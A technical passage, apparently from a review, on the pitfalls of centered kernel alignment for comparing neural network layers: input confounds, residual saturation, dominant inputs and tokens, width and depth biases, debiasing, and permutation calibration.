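The brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The calculation is an ordinary linear regression with one data point for each pair of inputs. The remainder dK can have negative eigenvalues, which the Gram matrix of a valid kernel cannot have, so the method sets them to zero. The deconfounded score is the CKA between the two corrected matrices. With the linear kernel, rotations and overall scaling still do not change this score.

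Suppose the centred Gram matrices of two layers each equal K⁰ plus a remainder one third its size, and the remainders are unrelated to K⁰ and to each other. The layers' CKA is then 1/(1 + 1/9), or 0.9, entirely because of K⁰. Subtracting K⁰ leaves two matrices with no overlap, at least before the eigenvalue correction.

Cui and colleagues used the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 CIFAR-10 images to illustrate the problem. Two networks with strong random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. Deconfounding reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

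In a larger follow-up test, they trained 50 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ImageNet network, block by block. They counted a pair as detected if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling those weights.

| Block | CKA, noise / shuffled | Deconfounded CKA, noise / shuffled |
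|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The correction works well up to block 4 and then almost stops working. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers of the two kinds of network may really differ, since ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. They also suggest that after many nonlinear layers the influence of the inputs may no longer be a simple multiple of K⁰. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the input's raised detection at block 5 to 78% against shuffled networks, but detection remained at 0% against noisy ones. This subtraction also discards whatever the earlier layers contributed.

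The other tests gave mixed results. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four kinds of picture and on four languages, expecting a network to change more when the new material was less like the old. Deconfounding raised the rank correlation between the similarity of the material and CKA (between the network before and after fine-tuning) from 0.80 to 0.90 for pictures and from −0.36 to 0.92 for languages. With only four languages, though, one pair in the wrong order changes the correlation a lot. When they used CKA to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, deconfounding raised the average correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

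Deconfounding is therefore most useful for early layers, where it can separate similarity due to training from similarity due to the photographs. However, it also removes some genuine agreement. If two networks both preserve differences in brightness because their task requires it, deconfounding removes that shared feature as if it were a confound. Reporting the scores with and without deconfounding avoids having to decide in advance which part of the similarity counts.

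### Equivalent codes that look different

A shared input structure can also make two equally good representations look less alike. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied symmetric inputs, such as directions on a circle, where rotating the whole set leaves it unchanged.

Their smallest example has four neurons with preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same offset φ does not change what the neurons can encode, because a linear readout turned by the same amount recovers every direction perfectly for any φ.

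The Gram matrix changes with φ. For example, when φ = 0, four inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° each activate one neuron, so every dot product between different inputs is 0 and all four inputs are equally far apart. When φ = 45°, each input activates two neurons at about 0.71 and shares one of them with each neighbour. The dot product is then 0.5 between neighbours and still 0 between opposite inputs, so the four inputs form a square, with opposite corners further apart than neighbours.

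After centring, the first Gram matrix has three nonzero eigenvalues and the second has two, all equal to 1. Linear CKA is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82, although the two codes contain the same information. No rotation of the activations turns one arrangement into the other, so CKA's invariance to rotation does not bring the score to 1.

The effect shrinks as neurons are added, if each still responds to half the circle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth measured it as the range over which a normalised entry of the Gram matrix varies with φ. When the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the range is (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.02 for sixteen. But the effect returns when neurons respond to narrower ranges, and training can also bring it back. In some of their simulations, 15 neurons lined up along four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all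 but four neurons.

Researchers trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Each network ended training with its own offset. CKA between two networks fell as their offsets moved apart (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the offset (0.03). CKA also varied when the researchers rotated the inputs to three standard pretrained vision models. They present this result only as proof that the effect can occur in such models, because they did not show that the rotated versions were equivalent for the models' tasks.

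Deconfounding cannot in general fix this. Rotating all the inputs leaves K⁰ unchanged, so α is the same for both codes and the method subtracts the same matrix from each. The difference between the two Gram matrices therefore stays the same, at least before the method corrects negative eigenvalues.

Whether the difference should affect the score depends on the task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth do not always consider this sensitivity a flaw, since someone may want to know whether each input activates one neuron or a mixture of several. The codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat all rotations alike, so the offset may matter for a network that must tell a 6 from a 9.

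## Linear CKA in networks of different depth

In one early use, linear CKA correctly detected when a network was too deep. Kornblith and colleagues took a 10-layer convolutional network without residual connections and repeated its layers two, four and eight times. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and drew a heatmap for each.

| Layers | Repetition | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 93.9% |
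| 18 | 2 times | 94.8% |
| 34 | 4 times | 93.7% |
| 66 | 8 times | 91.3% |

Doubling the depth raised accuracy, but increasing it further lowered accuracy. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To test whether these layers were still useful, Kornblith and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations of each layer. In the shallower networks, classifier accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer. In the 66-layer network, it stopped rising less than halfway through. The CKA heatmap showed the same plateau, although CKA uses no labels.

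Linear CKA also matched layers between architectures. In comparisons of networks with different depths, with and without residual connections, the deeper network's extra layers fell between the shallower network's layers, not after them. CCA and the other older measures showed no meaningful correspondence.

The first result depends on the classifiers, because two layers can have a CKA score close to 1 even when the later one does useful work. In deep networks this happens mainly because each residual block may add only a little to the representation it receives, or because a few inputs may have very large activations.

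### Small additions in residual networks

Because each residual block adds its output to its input, a layer's activations still contain what earlier blocks put there, unless a later block cancels it. An idealised calculation shows how this keeps linear CKA high. Let K₀ be the centred Gram matrix before the first block. Suppose that each block adds a matrix Gᵢ one tenth the size of K₀, and that every Gᵢ is orthogonal to K₀ and to the other additions. In other words, each block writes its output into new components, uncorrelated with everything already there. After m blocks,

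K_m = K₀ + G₁ + … + G_m

⟨K₀, K_m⟩ = ‖K₀‖² and ‖K_m‖² = ‖K₀‖² (1 + 0.01m)

CKA(K₀, K_m) = 1/√(1 + 0.01m)

After ten blocks, CKA with the start is 1/√1.1, or about 0.95. If each addition spreads its variance over as many components as K₀ has, ten blocks double the total variance, so half of the variance in the last layer is new, yet CKA has dropped by only 0.05. The normalised Procrustes similarity, which does not square the variances, would be 0.71. Linear CKA reaches 0.71 only after 100 blocks, when the total variance is eleven times the original.

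Real blocks also strengthen, weaken and overwrite components that are already present. If all ten blocks added the same activations, the sum of these additions would be ten times as long as a single one, its Gram matrix would be a hundred times as large, and CKA with the starting activations would be about 0.10. Residual connections therefore lead to saturation only when the blocks make small and mostly different additions.

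Saturation makes it hard to tell which layer of a deep network best matches a given layer of a shallow one. Suppose the shallow network has 10 blocks, as above, and the deep one has 40 blocks and starts from the same K₀. In the favourable case, every four blocks of the deep network together add exactly what one block of the shallow network adds. In the unfavourable case, the two networks add unrelated components and share only K₀. The table gives linear CKA between block 5 of the shallow network and five positions in the deep one.

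| Position in the deep network | Start | Block 10 | Block 20 | Block 30 | Block 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same additions | 0.976 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Unrelated additions | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.941 | 0.930 |

With the same additions, block 20 is the correct match and has the highest score, but blocks 16 and 24 are only 0.005 behind. A slightly different sample of inputs or another random seed could easily reverse this order. With unrelated additions, every block of the shallow network matches best with the very start of the deep one, and all the scores are still above 0.9.

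Real networks probably lie between these cases. If r is the cosine between the Gram matrices that corresponding blocks add, the correct layer has the highest CKA in this model only when r is above about one half. Below that, the maximum moves back to the start, which contains only the shared part. A high maximum is therefore poor evidence of a correct match, and searching over many layers also inflates it. The shape of the row is more informative, since a clear peak at an intermediate depth suggests that the two networks share much of what they add.

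### The block structure of large ResNets

Accumulated additions produce scores that decline gradually with the distance between layers. The heatmaps of large networks, however, show a bright square of near-identical layers with a visible edge, which Nguyen and colleagues named the block structure. They trained residual networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 with 32 to 164 layers at the standard width, and others with 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. The block appeared as the networks became deeper or wider, mostly in the last two of their three stages. Its size and position varied between random seeds.

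Wide networks without residual connections also developed a block, so residual connections are not necessary for one. Whether a block appeared depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. Networks too small to show a block when trained on all of CIFAR-10 showed one when trained on a fraction of that dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, a block appeared only at greater depth.

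Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to the first principal component. In the layers that form the block, this component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. A map of the squared cosine between the layers' first components closely resembled the CKA heatmap, as expected from the formula for linear CKA when one component dominates. Removing the first component from every layer almost eliminated the block. In smaller networks, removing it barely changed the heatmap.

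Two further experiments suggested that the layers in the block structure contribute little to classification. The accuracy of linear probes rose steadily with depth in networks without a block structure, but hardly at all inside one. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted residual blocks one by one from the end of each stage, leaving the residual connections in place. In networks with a block structure, deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy, unlike in networks without one. However, the ReLU units in these layers, which output zero for negative inputs, switched on and off about as often as those elsewhere in the network, so the layers were not simply passing their input along.

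A heatmap comparing two seeds of a 38-layer ResNet at standard width looked much like a heatmap comparing one network with itself. In the wide and deep networks, layers outside the block still resembled each other across seeds, but those inside it were highly dissimilar. Across architectures with similar accuracy, layers at the same relative depth matched when the networks had no block, but layers in a block resembled nothing in the other network.

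Someone comparing a 38-layer ResNet with a 164-layer one could therefore conclude that the later layers of the deeper network compute something the shallower network does not, and that they all compute the same thing, but both conclusions would depend on a single component.

### The images behind the block

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) asked which inputs produce that component. They measured each test image's position along the first component of a layer in the block. Most images lay close together, but a small group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant datapoints were the same throughout the block. Networks without a block had no such group.

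The dominant images within each network looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet with 164 layers, and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. In a network trained on scans of lymph nodes, they had clear pink backgrounds. To test whether colour was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the first network, the plain blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while the plain white images produced much smaller ones. These results were reversed in the second network.

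They then left the dominant images out of the comparison, without retraining the networks. In all three 164-layer ResNets they examined, the block disappeared once they excluded the 10% of test images with the largest values on the first component. In one of the three, excluding 1% was enough. The share of dominant images varies a good deal between networks. A random batch of 128 images contained 14 dominant images for a 38-layer ResNet at ten times the standard width, and 2 for a 164-layer ResNet.

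This explains why the block is so uniform within a network and so different between networks. Within a network, the same images lie far out in every layer of the block. If a different tenth of the images dominates in each of two networks, with no overlap, each first component approximately separates one tenth of the images from the rest. The correlation between these two groupings is −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11, and its square is 0.012. Linear CKA would be about 0.01, even if the two networks arranged the remaining 80% of the images identically.

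The heatmap also depends on the test images. Nguyen and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the block remained with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and with images from CIFAR-100, but lymph node scans gave a substantially different heatmap. Changing the kernel also changes the heatmap, since the linear kernel produces particularly strong blocks.

The block takes shape early in training. In a ResNet with 110 layers, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing for much longer, so heatmaps from different stages of training can look the same even though different images produce the block.

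### Training without a block

Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever a layer's first component explained more than 20% of the variance. This eliminated the block without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the block isn't necessary for good performance.

| Training data | Layers and width | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110, standard width | 94.3% | 94.4% |
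| CIFAR-10 | 164, standard width | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38, ten times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 224, standard width | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38, ten times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56, standard width | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 38, ten times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |

Several ordinary training methods had a similar effect. Shake-Shake regularisation, which mixes parallel branches at random, eliminated the block at every size tested. Starting from a pretrained network, using batches of 16 images instead of 128, and randomly altering the colours of the training images all weakened it. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining also made networks from different seeds more similar to one another, as one would expect if the dominant images had made the networks look less alike than they were. Nguyen and colleagues caution that each method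 may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the block.

A block in a heatmap partly reflects a real feature of the network. The dominant component comes from real properties of the images, persists through many layers and reappears when the network is given a plain coloured square. But the block can mislead people into thinking that the layers treat images in general alike. The removal experiment is strong evidence against that inference, because the same layers no longer looked nearly identical after at most a tenth of the images were removed.

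The probes and deletions do show that many layers in the block were of little use for classification. But the block cannot establish this, because it depends on a minority of images, whereas the probes and deletions measured accuracy on the whole test set. Large networks trained on little data may simply tend to have both dominant images and redundant layers. Deleting layers from networks trained with the penalty would help to separate the two. If those layers were just as dispensable, redundancy would not depend on the block.

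### One token in language models

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small image datasets and left language models to later research. Transformer language models also have dominant inputs. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the middle layers a few tokens have far larger activations than the rest, known as massive activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these occur almost exclusively on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Nearly all the models tested there had them on the first token, whatever that token was, because the first token can attend only to itself and so the attention step treats it the same way in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, whose feed-forward part amplifies the token's activations to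 hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token forces a layer's activations towards a single direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value σ₁ of the activation matrix then satisfies

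σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The inequality holds because the right-hand side is the sum of the squared activations along the first token's direction, and σ₁² is the largest such sum along any direction. When M is far larger than R, one direction accounts for nearly all of the total squared activation.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, the first token's activations grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate, fell sharply in the same layers. To test the cause, they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token alone in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's activations then stayed within twice the size of the other tokens', and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

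These experiments measured entropy and singular values, not CKA, but their implication for linear CKA follows from its formula. Suppose that each row of the activation matrix is one token of a 100-token text, and that the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. In every layer where this holds, the first component separates the first token from the rest, so linear CKA between any two such layers is above 0.999, no matter how differently they arrange the other 99 tokens.

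The same calculation applies to layers of two different models. Two ResNets usually have different dominant images, which pushes their score towards 0, whereas two language models usually share their dominant token, which pushes their score towards 1. The middle layers of a 12-layer and a 48-layer language model could therefore appear almost interchangeable merely because both models have a massive activation at the start of the text.

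Using one row per text instead of one per token does not always prevent a first token with very large activations from dominating linear CKA. Many studies average a text's activations over its tokens. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the first token adds a vector of length 20 to the average of a 50-token text and one of length 10 to that of a 100-token text, while the other tokens together add at most 1. If the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, the largest principal component then reflects little more than the number of tokens in each text. Using only the last token avoids this, unless that token is a full stop or a line break, which can also have very large activations.

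A constant row causes the opposite error. RoBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text at once, places the same marker at the start of every text, and classifiers often use only that marker's activations. Before the first layer, these activations are identical for all texts, so centring reduces them to zeros. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) used CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to fine-tune, treating low similarity as a sign of importance. The first layer consistently scored near 0 because of this centring, so it appeared almost maximally important. Including or excluding it changed the results on a standard set of language tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

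### Similar layers and redundant layers

Layer-similarity maps remain common in work on transformers and have become more detailed. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 11 sites in every layer, or 352 in a 32-layer model, and computes linear CKA between all of the roughly 62,000 pairs. *CAST* (2025), which uses a Gaussian kernel, divides transformer layers into early, middle and late phases, and the middle layers form a coherent block. A middle block is therefore not specific to the linear kernel, though this alone does not rule out that a few unusual tokens cause it.

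High CKA between the layers in such a block does not show that they can be removed. In the idealised residual network above, the CKA between each residual block's input and output is at least 0.995, even though the block adds a tenth of the original variance in entirely new components.

Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, looked for a boundary between necessary and unnecessary layers so that they could remove the unnecessary ones. Partway through training, they replaced the last part of an image classifier with a small new output layer, then continued training. This removed between 35% and 94% of the parameters, depending on the network and dataset. Many late layers were redundant. For example, on a dataset of clothing pictures, a ResNet with 10 layers lost 72% of its parameters and its accuracy went from 93.32% to 93.27%.

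Sciandra and colleagues chose the cut by comparing the variance within classes with the variance between them, then checked whether CKA between successive layers dipped at the same place. The lowest scores matched the cut in ResNets, where they compared whole residual blocks, but often did not in plain convolutional and fully connected networks. They note that the scores were often uniformly high, so the lowest one carried little information. A CKA map can correctly show that a network has more layers than it needs without helping much to decide which ones to remove.

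*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where similar layers were not interchangeable. The study used 272 datasets to examine TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table after seeing labelled examples. The linear CKA map of its 24 layers has a pronounced block in the middle. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance stays high throughout the middle layers, so one dominant component does not explain the block. The block therefore differs from the one in large ResNets and is a better candidate for layers that really do treat most inputs alike.

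Even so, replacing the 24 layers with repeated copies of any one of them lowered accuracy on average, and running the original layers in shuffled or reversed order lowered it on most tasks. These are severe changes, made without retraining the model. The results show that the layers perform different operations, but not that every layer in the block is necessary.

Gong and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each layer. Across 72 datasets, average accuracy rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last, so most of the useful information was available early. About 72% of predictions had settled on their final class by the tenth layer. The later layers added little for clear-cut rows and helped most with ambiguous ones, whose nearest neighbours in the table belonged to different classes. A CKA score for two layers combines both kinds of row, so if the ambiguous rows contribute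 little to the variance, the score can stay close to 1 even when the later layer corrects many of their predictions.

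## How sample size, width and searching over layers raise the score

Ordinary linear CKA is above 0 even between two tables of unrelated random numbers, and it is about 0.5 if the tables have as many columns as rows. This excess grows with the number of dimensions the two layers use and shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Comparisons of networks of different depth often inflate the score further, because people search all pairs of layers and report the highest score.

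### The chance level

The chance level is the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs of one representation with those of the other, so that row 1 of X might be matched with row 57 of Y. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give an exact formula for it in *From Plato to Aristotle*, though statisticians already knew the formula for the RV coefficient.

One way to derive the formula is to average a Gram matrix over all possible shuffles. Let K̄ and L̄ be the centred Gram matrices of X and Y. Re-pairing the inputs shuffles the rows and columns of L̄ in the same way. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal entry of L̄ becomes tr(L̄)/n, and all the other entries take one common value. Each row of a centred Gram matrix sums to 0, so this common value must be −tr(L̄)/(n(n − 1)). The average is therefore the centring matrix H times tr(L̄)/(n − 1), and its overlap with K̄ is tr(K̄) tr(L̄)/(n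 − 1). Shuffling does not change the size of either matrix, so

average CKA = tr(K̄) tr(L̄) / ( (n − 1) · ‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖ ) = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios, or effective numbers of dimensions, of the two centred Gram matrices. The last step holds because tr(K̄) is the sum of the eigenvalues and ‖K̄‖² is the sum of their squares. The formula is valid for any kernel.

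For a layer of p neurons with independent Gaussian activations, the participation ratio is about (n − 1)p/(n + p). The chance level for two such layers is then p/(n + p), which is one half when p = n.

| Neurons in each layer | Chance level, 1,024 inputs | Chance level, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

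Real layers usually have a much lower chance level than Gaussian layers of the same width, because a few components account for most of the variance in real layers. Two layers with a participation ratio of 16 have a chance level of 0.016 with 1,024 inputs, whether they have 100 neurons or 10,000. Adding neurons raises the chance level only if it also raises the participation ratio.

Greater width often seems to raise the score, an effect that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls the width confounder. The paper compared vision models of the same family but different widths on 1,024 images. The score that a pair had to exceed to beat chance rose with the pair's total width, with a correlation of 0.88.

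Width also inflates the score of layers that really are similar. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part that both layers share and a private part, all independent and Gaussian, and that the shared part makes up half of the variance. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be 0.5², or 0.25. With n inputs it is about

(p + 0.25n) / (p + n)

This is a weighted average of 1 and the true value. It gives 0.63 for 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and 0.92 for 8,192 neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* includes a proof that in this model the score tends to 1 as the width grows, for any amount of sharing.

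### Debiased CKA

The excess comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is positive in both matrices and stays on the diagonal after any shuffle. In very wide random layers, different inputs have nearly perpendicular activation vectors, so the off-diagonal entries are close to zero. Both matrices then resemble the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1.

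The unbiased HSIC estimator, which Le Song and colleagues derived, leaves out the diagonals. Let K̊ and L̊ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let S_K and S_L be the sums of all their entries. The estimate is

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [ tr(K̊L̊) + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̊L̊1 / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The second and third terms do the centring. After random re-pairing, the averages of the three terms in the square brackets are S_K S_L times 1/(n(n − 1)), 1/((n − 1)(n − 2)) and −2/(n(n − 2)), respectively. These three fractions add up to 0.

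Debiased CKA uses this estimate in place of all three HSIC values in the CKA formula. Its chance level is 0 at any width, and it can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues also give its spread under re-pairing as a root-mean-square score of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs and 0.014 for 100.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared the ordinary and debiased scores on random matrices. They fixed one matrix at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features and varied the other from 10 to 250,000 features. The ordinary score rose steeply with the number of features, as the chance formula implies, which gives 0.07 for 10 features and 0.71 for 250,000. Debiased CKA stayed at about 0 throughout.

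One study compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Brain data are difficult for ordinary CKA because experiments have few stimuli and many measurements. The functional MRI data covered 720 images, with about 1,000 measurement points in the primary visual cortex but only about 110 in one face-selective area. By the chance formula, random data the size of the visual cortex data would score about twice as high against any given network layer as random data the size of the face-selective area's data.

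For each brain region, Murphy and colleagues compared the real recordings with the same recordings in shuffled order and with random numbers. Ordinary CKA was high for random numbers. For the MRI data, it was only slightly higher in the correct order than in shuffled order, and for magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG), it was the same in both orders. Debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data. In the correct order, it was small but positive for MRI and about 0 for MEG. Debiased CKA also reproduced a pattern from earlier work, in which early visual areas best match a network's early layers and later areas best match its later layers.

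Shuffled recordings and random numbers of the same size gave different ordinary CKA scores. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly responds to a general structure of brain activity. The chance formula offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling preserves the recordings' participation ratio, whereas independent random numbers have a higher one because their variance is spread much more evenly.

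Debiasing also changes the effect of a single huge input. In the earlier example of a 100-token text with a huge first token, ordinary CKA is close to 1 because that token's dot product with itself is by far the largest entry in both Gram matrices. Debiasing removes that entry, so the largest remaining ones are the first token's dot products with the other 99 tokens. Debiased CKA is then roughly the correlation between those 99 tokens' positions along the first token's direction in one layer and in the other. The score can now be far from 1, but it is still determined by a single direction in each layer. When there are many dominant inputs, debiasing doesn't remove the large dot products between them. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues finding block structure in large ResNets even with unbiased HSIC estimates.

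### A distance that can be estimated without bias

Debiased CKA is not strictly unbiased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally not an unbiased estimate of the ratio. In November 2026, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator when the recorded neurons are a random sample from a larger population.

The proof uses two very simple systems. In the first, every neuron computes the same function of the input. In the second, each neuron computes that function with probability q and otherwise computes another function, uncorrelated with the first. The true linear CKA is

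q / √(q² + (1 − q)²)

If we record N neurons from the second system, only the number that compute the first function tells us anything about q. This number follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in q. The true score is not a polynomial in q, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of q. This argument does not cover the usual case in artificial networks, where researchers record every neuron in a layer.

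Ordinary CKA can be biased upwards or downwards, depending on what the recorded neurons represent. For example, two unrelated Gaussian tables with as many neurons as inputs score about 0.5. If these neurons are the entire layer, the score is too high, because it would be 0 with unlimited inputs. If they are a sample from an unlimited population in which every input is equally far from every other, the score is too low, because the complete populations of the two systems have identical Gram matrices and the true score is therefore 1.

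The centred kernel distance (CKD) avoids the ratio:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L)

Here each Gram matrix is divided by its layer's number of neurons. Because CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC values, an unbiased estimate of each gives an unbiased estimate of the whole. The estimator leaves out every comparison of an input with itself and, in the first two terms, of a neuron with itself. Xiong and colleagues also bound its variance by a constant times

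CKD² · ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/p_X + 1/p_Y

and p_X and p_Y are the numbers of sampled neurons. The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. It does mean that adding inputs stops helping once they far outnumber the neurons, and the same is true in reverse. In tests on three brain regions in each of two monkeys and four trained networks, small samples recovered the ranking of pairwise similarities better with CKD than with CKA.

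CKD, like HSIC, depends on the scale of the activations. This is a serious drawback when comparing networks whose activations differ in size for unimportant reasons, and Xiong and colleagues do not present CKD as a better measure than CKA.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Reporting only the highest score favours the deeper networks even if no pair is related, because the highest of 2,304 chance scores is usually above the highest of 144. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls this the depth confounder.

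The effect of the number of pairs, M, has a simple bound. Suppose that the probability of one pair exceeding its average chance score by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread of chance scores. The probability that at least one of M pairs does so is at most M times as large. This bound falls below 1 only when t exceeds σ√(2 ln M), so the expected excess of the maximum is at most a constant times

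σ √(ln M)

The logarithm of the number of layer pairs is 4.97 for two 12-layer networks (144 pairs) and 7.74 for two 48-layer networks (2,304 pairs), so the bound is about 25% higher for the deeper networks. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 48-layer one gives 576 pairs and a bound about 13% higher than for two 12-layer networks. The bound holds even when scores for neighbouring layers are correlated, but the correlation makes the actual excess smaller.

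This excess can be tiny in absolute terms. If chance scores are roughly normal with the spread given above for debiased CKA, searching 2,304 pairs adds at most about 0.005 with 1,024 inputs and about 0.06 with 100.

With ordinary CKA, searching has a second effect that can be much larger. The bound assumes that all pairs have the same average chance score, but layers differ in participation ratio. Suppose one layer in each network has a participation ratio of 200 and all the others have 20. With 1,024 inputs, the average chance score is about 0.02 for most pairs but about 0.20 for the pair of layers with a ratio of 200, and the maximum over all pairs will usually be at least that high. A deeper network is more likely to contain such a layer.

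*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* simulated pairs of networks with purely random layers. Each network had between 2 and 128 layers, and each layer was eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The maximum linear CKA was systematically higher for 128 layers than for 2, although no two layers had anything in common.

### Permutation calibration

To correct for both width and searching, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes measuring the chance level by shuffling the inputs. For the maximum over layer pairs, the steps are:

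1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, with the same shuffle for all its layers. Compute the whole grid again and take its maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 with new shuffles, at least 200 in total.
4. Sort these maxima together with s. For a 5% significance level and 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values, counted from the lowest.
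5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If the real maximum is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays 1. For two unrelated networks, the probability of a calibrated score above 0 is at most 5%. The same shuffles also give a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as s and n is the number of shuffles.

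The shuffled results must go through the same search over layers as the real ones. In the simulation with random layers, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores for deeper networks. A single pair chosen in advance can be calibrated with the same steps, without the search.

For linear CKA the procedure is fast, because shuffling only reorders a Gram matrix already in memory. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling has to preserve the groups.

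### The dispute over convergence with model size

The correction matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. The evidence included rising similarity between vision and language models. But larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so some of this rise could be due to chance.

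*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 images and their captions. In each pair, a vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. The researchers took each pair's highest score over all layers and correlated it with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

They also used a local measure, neighbour overlap. This is the fraction of an input's 10 nearest neighbours that the two representations share, averaged over all inputs. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

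| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

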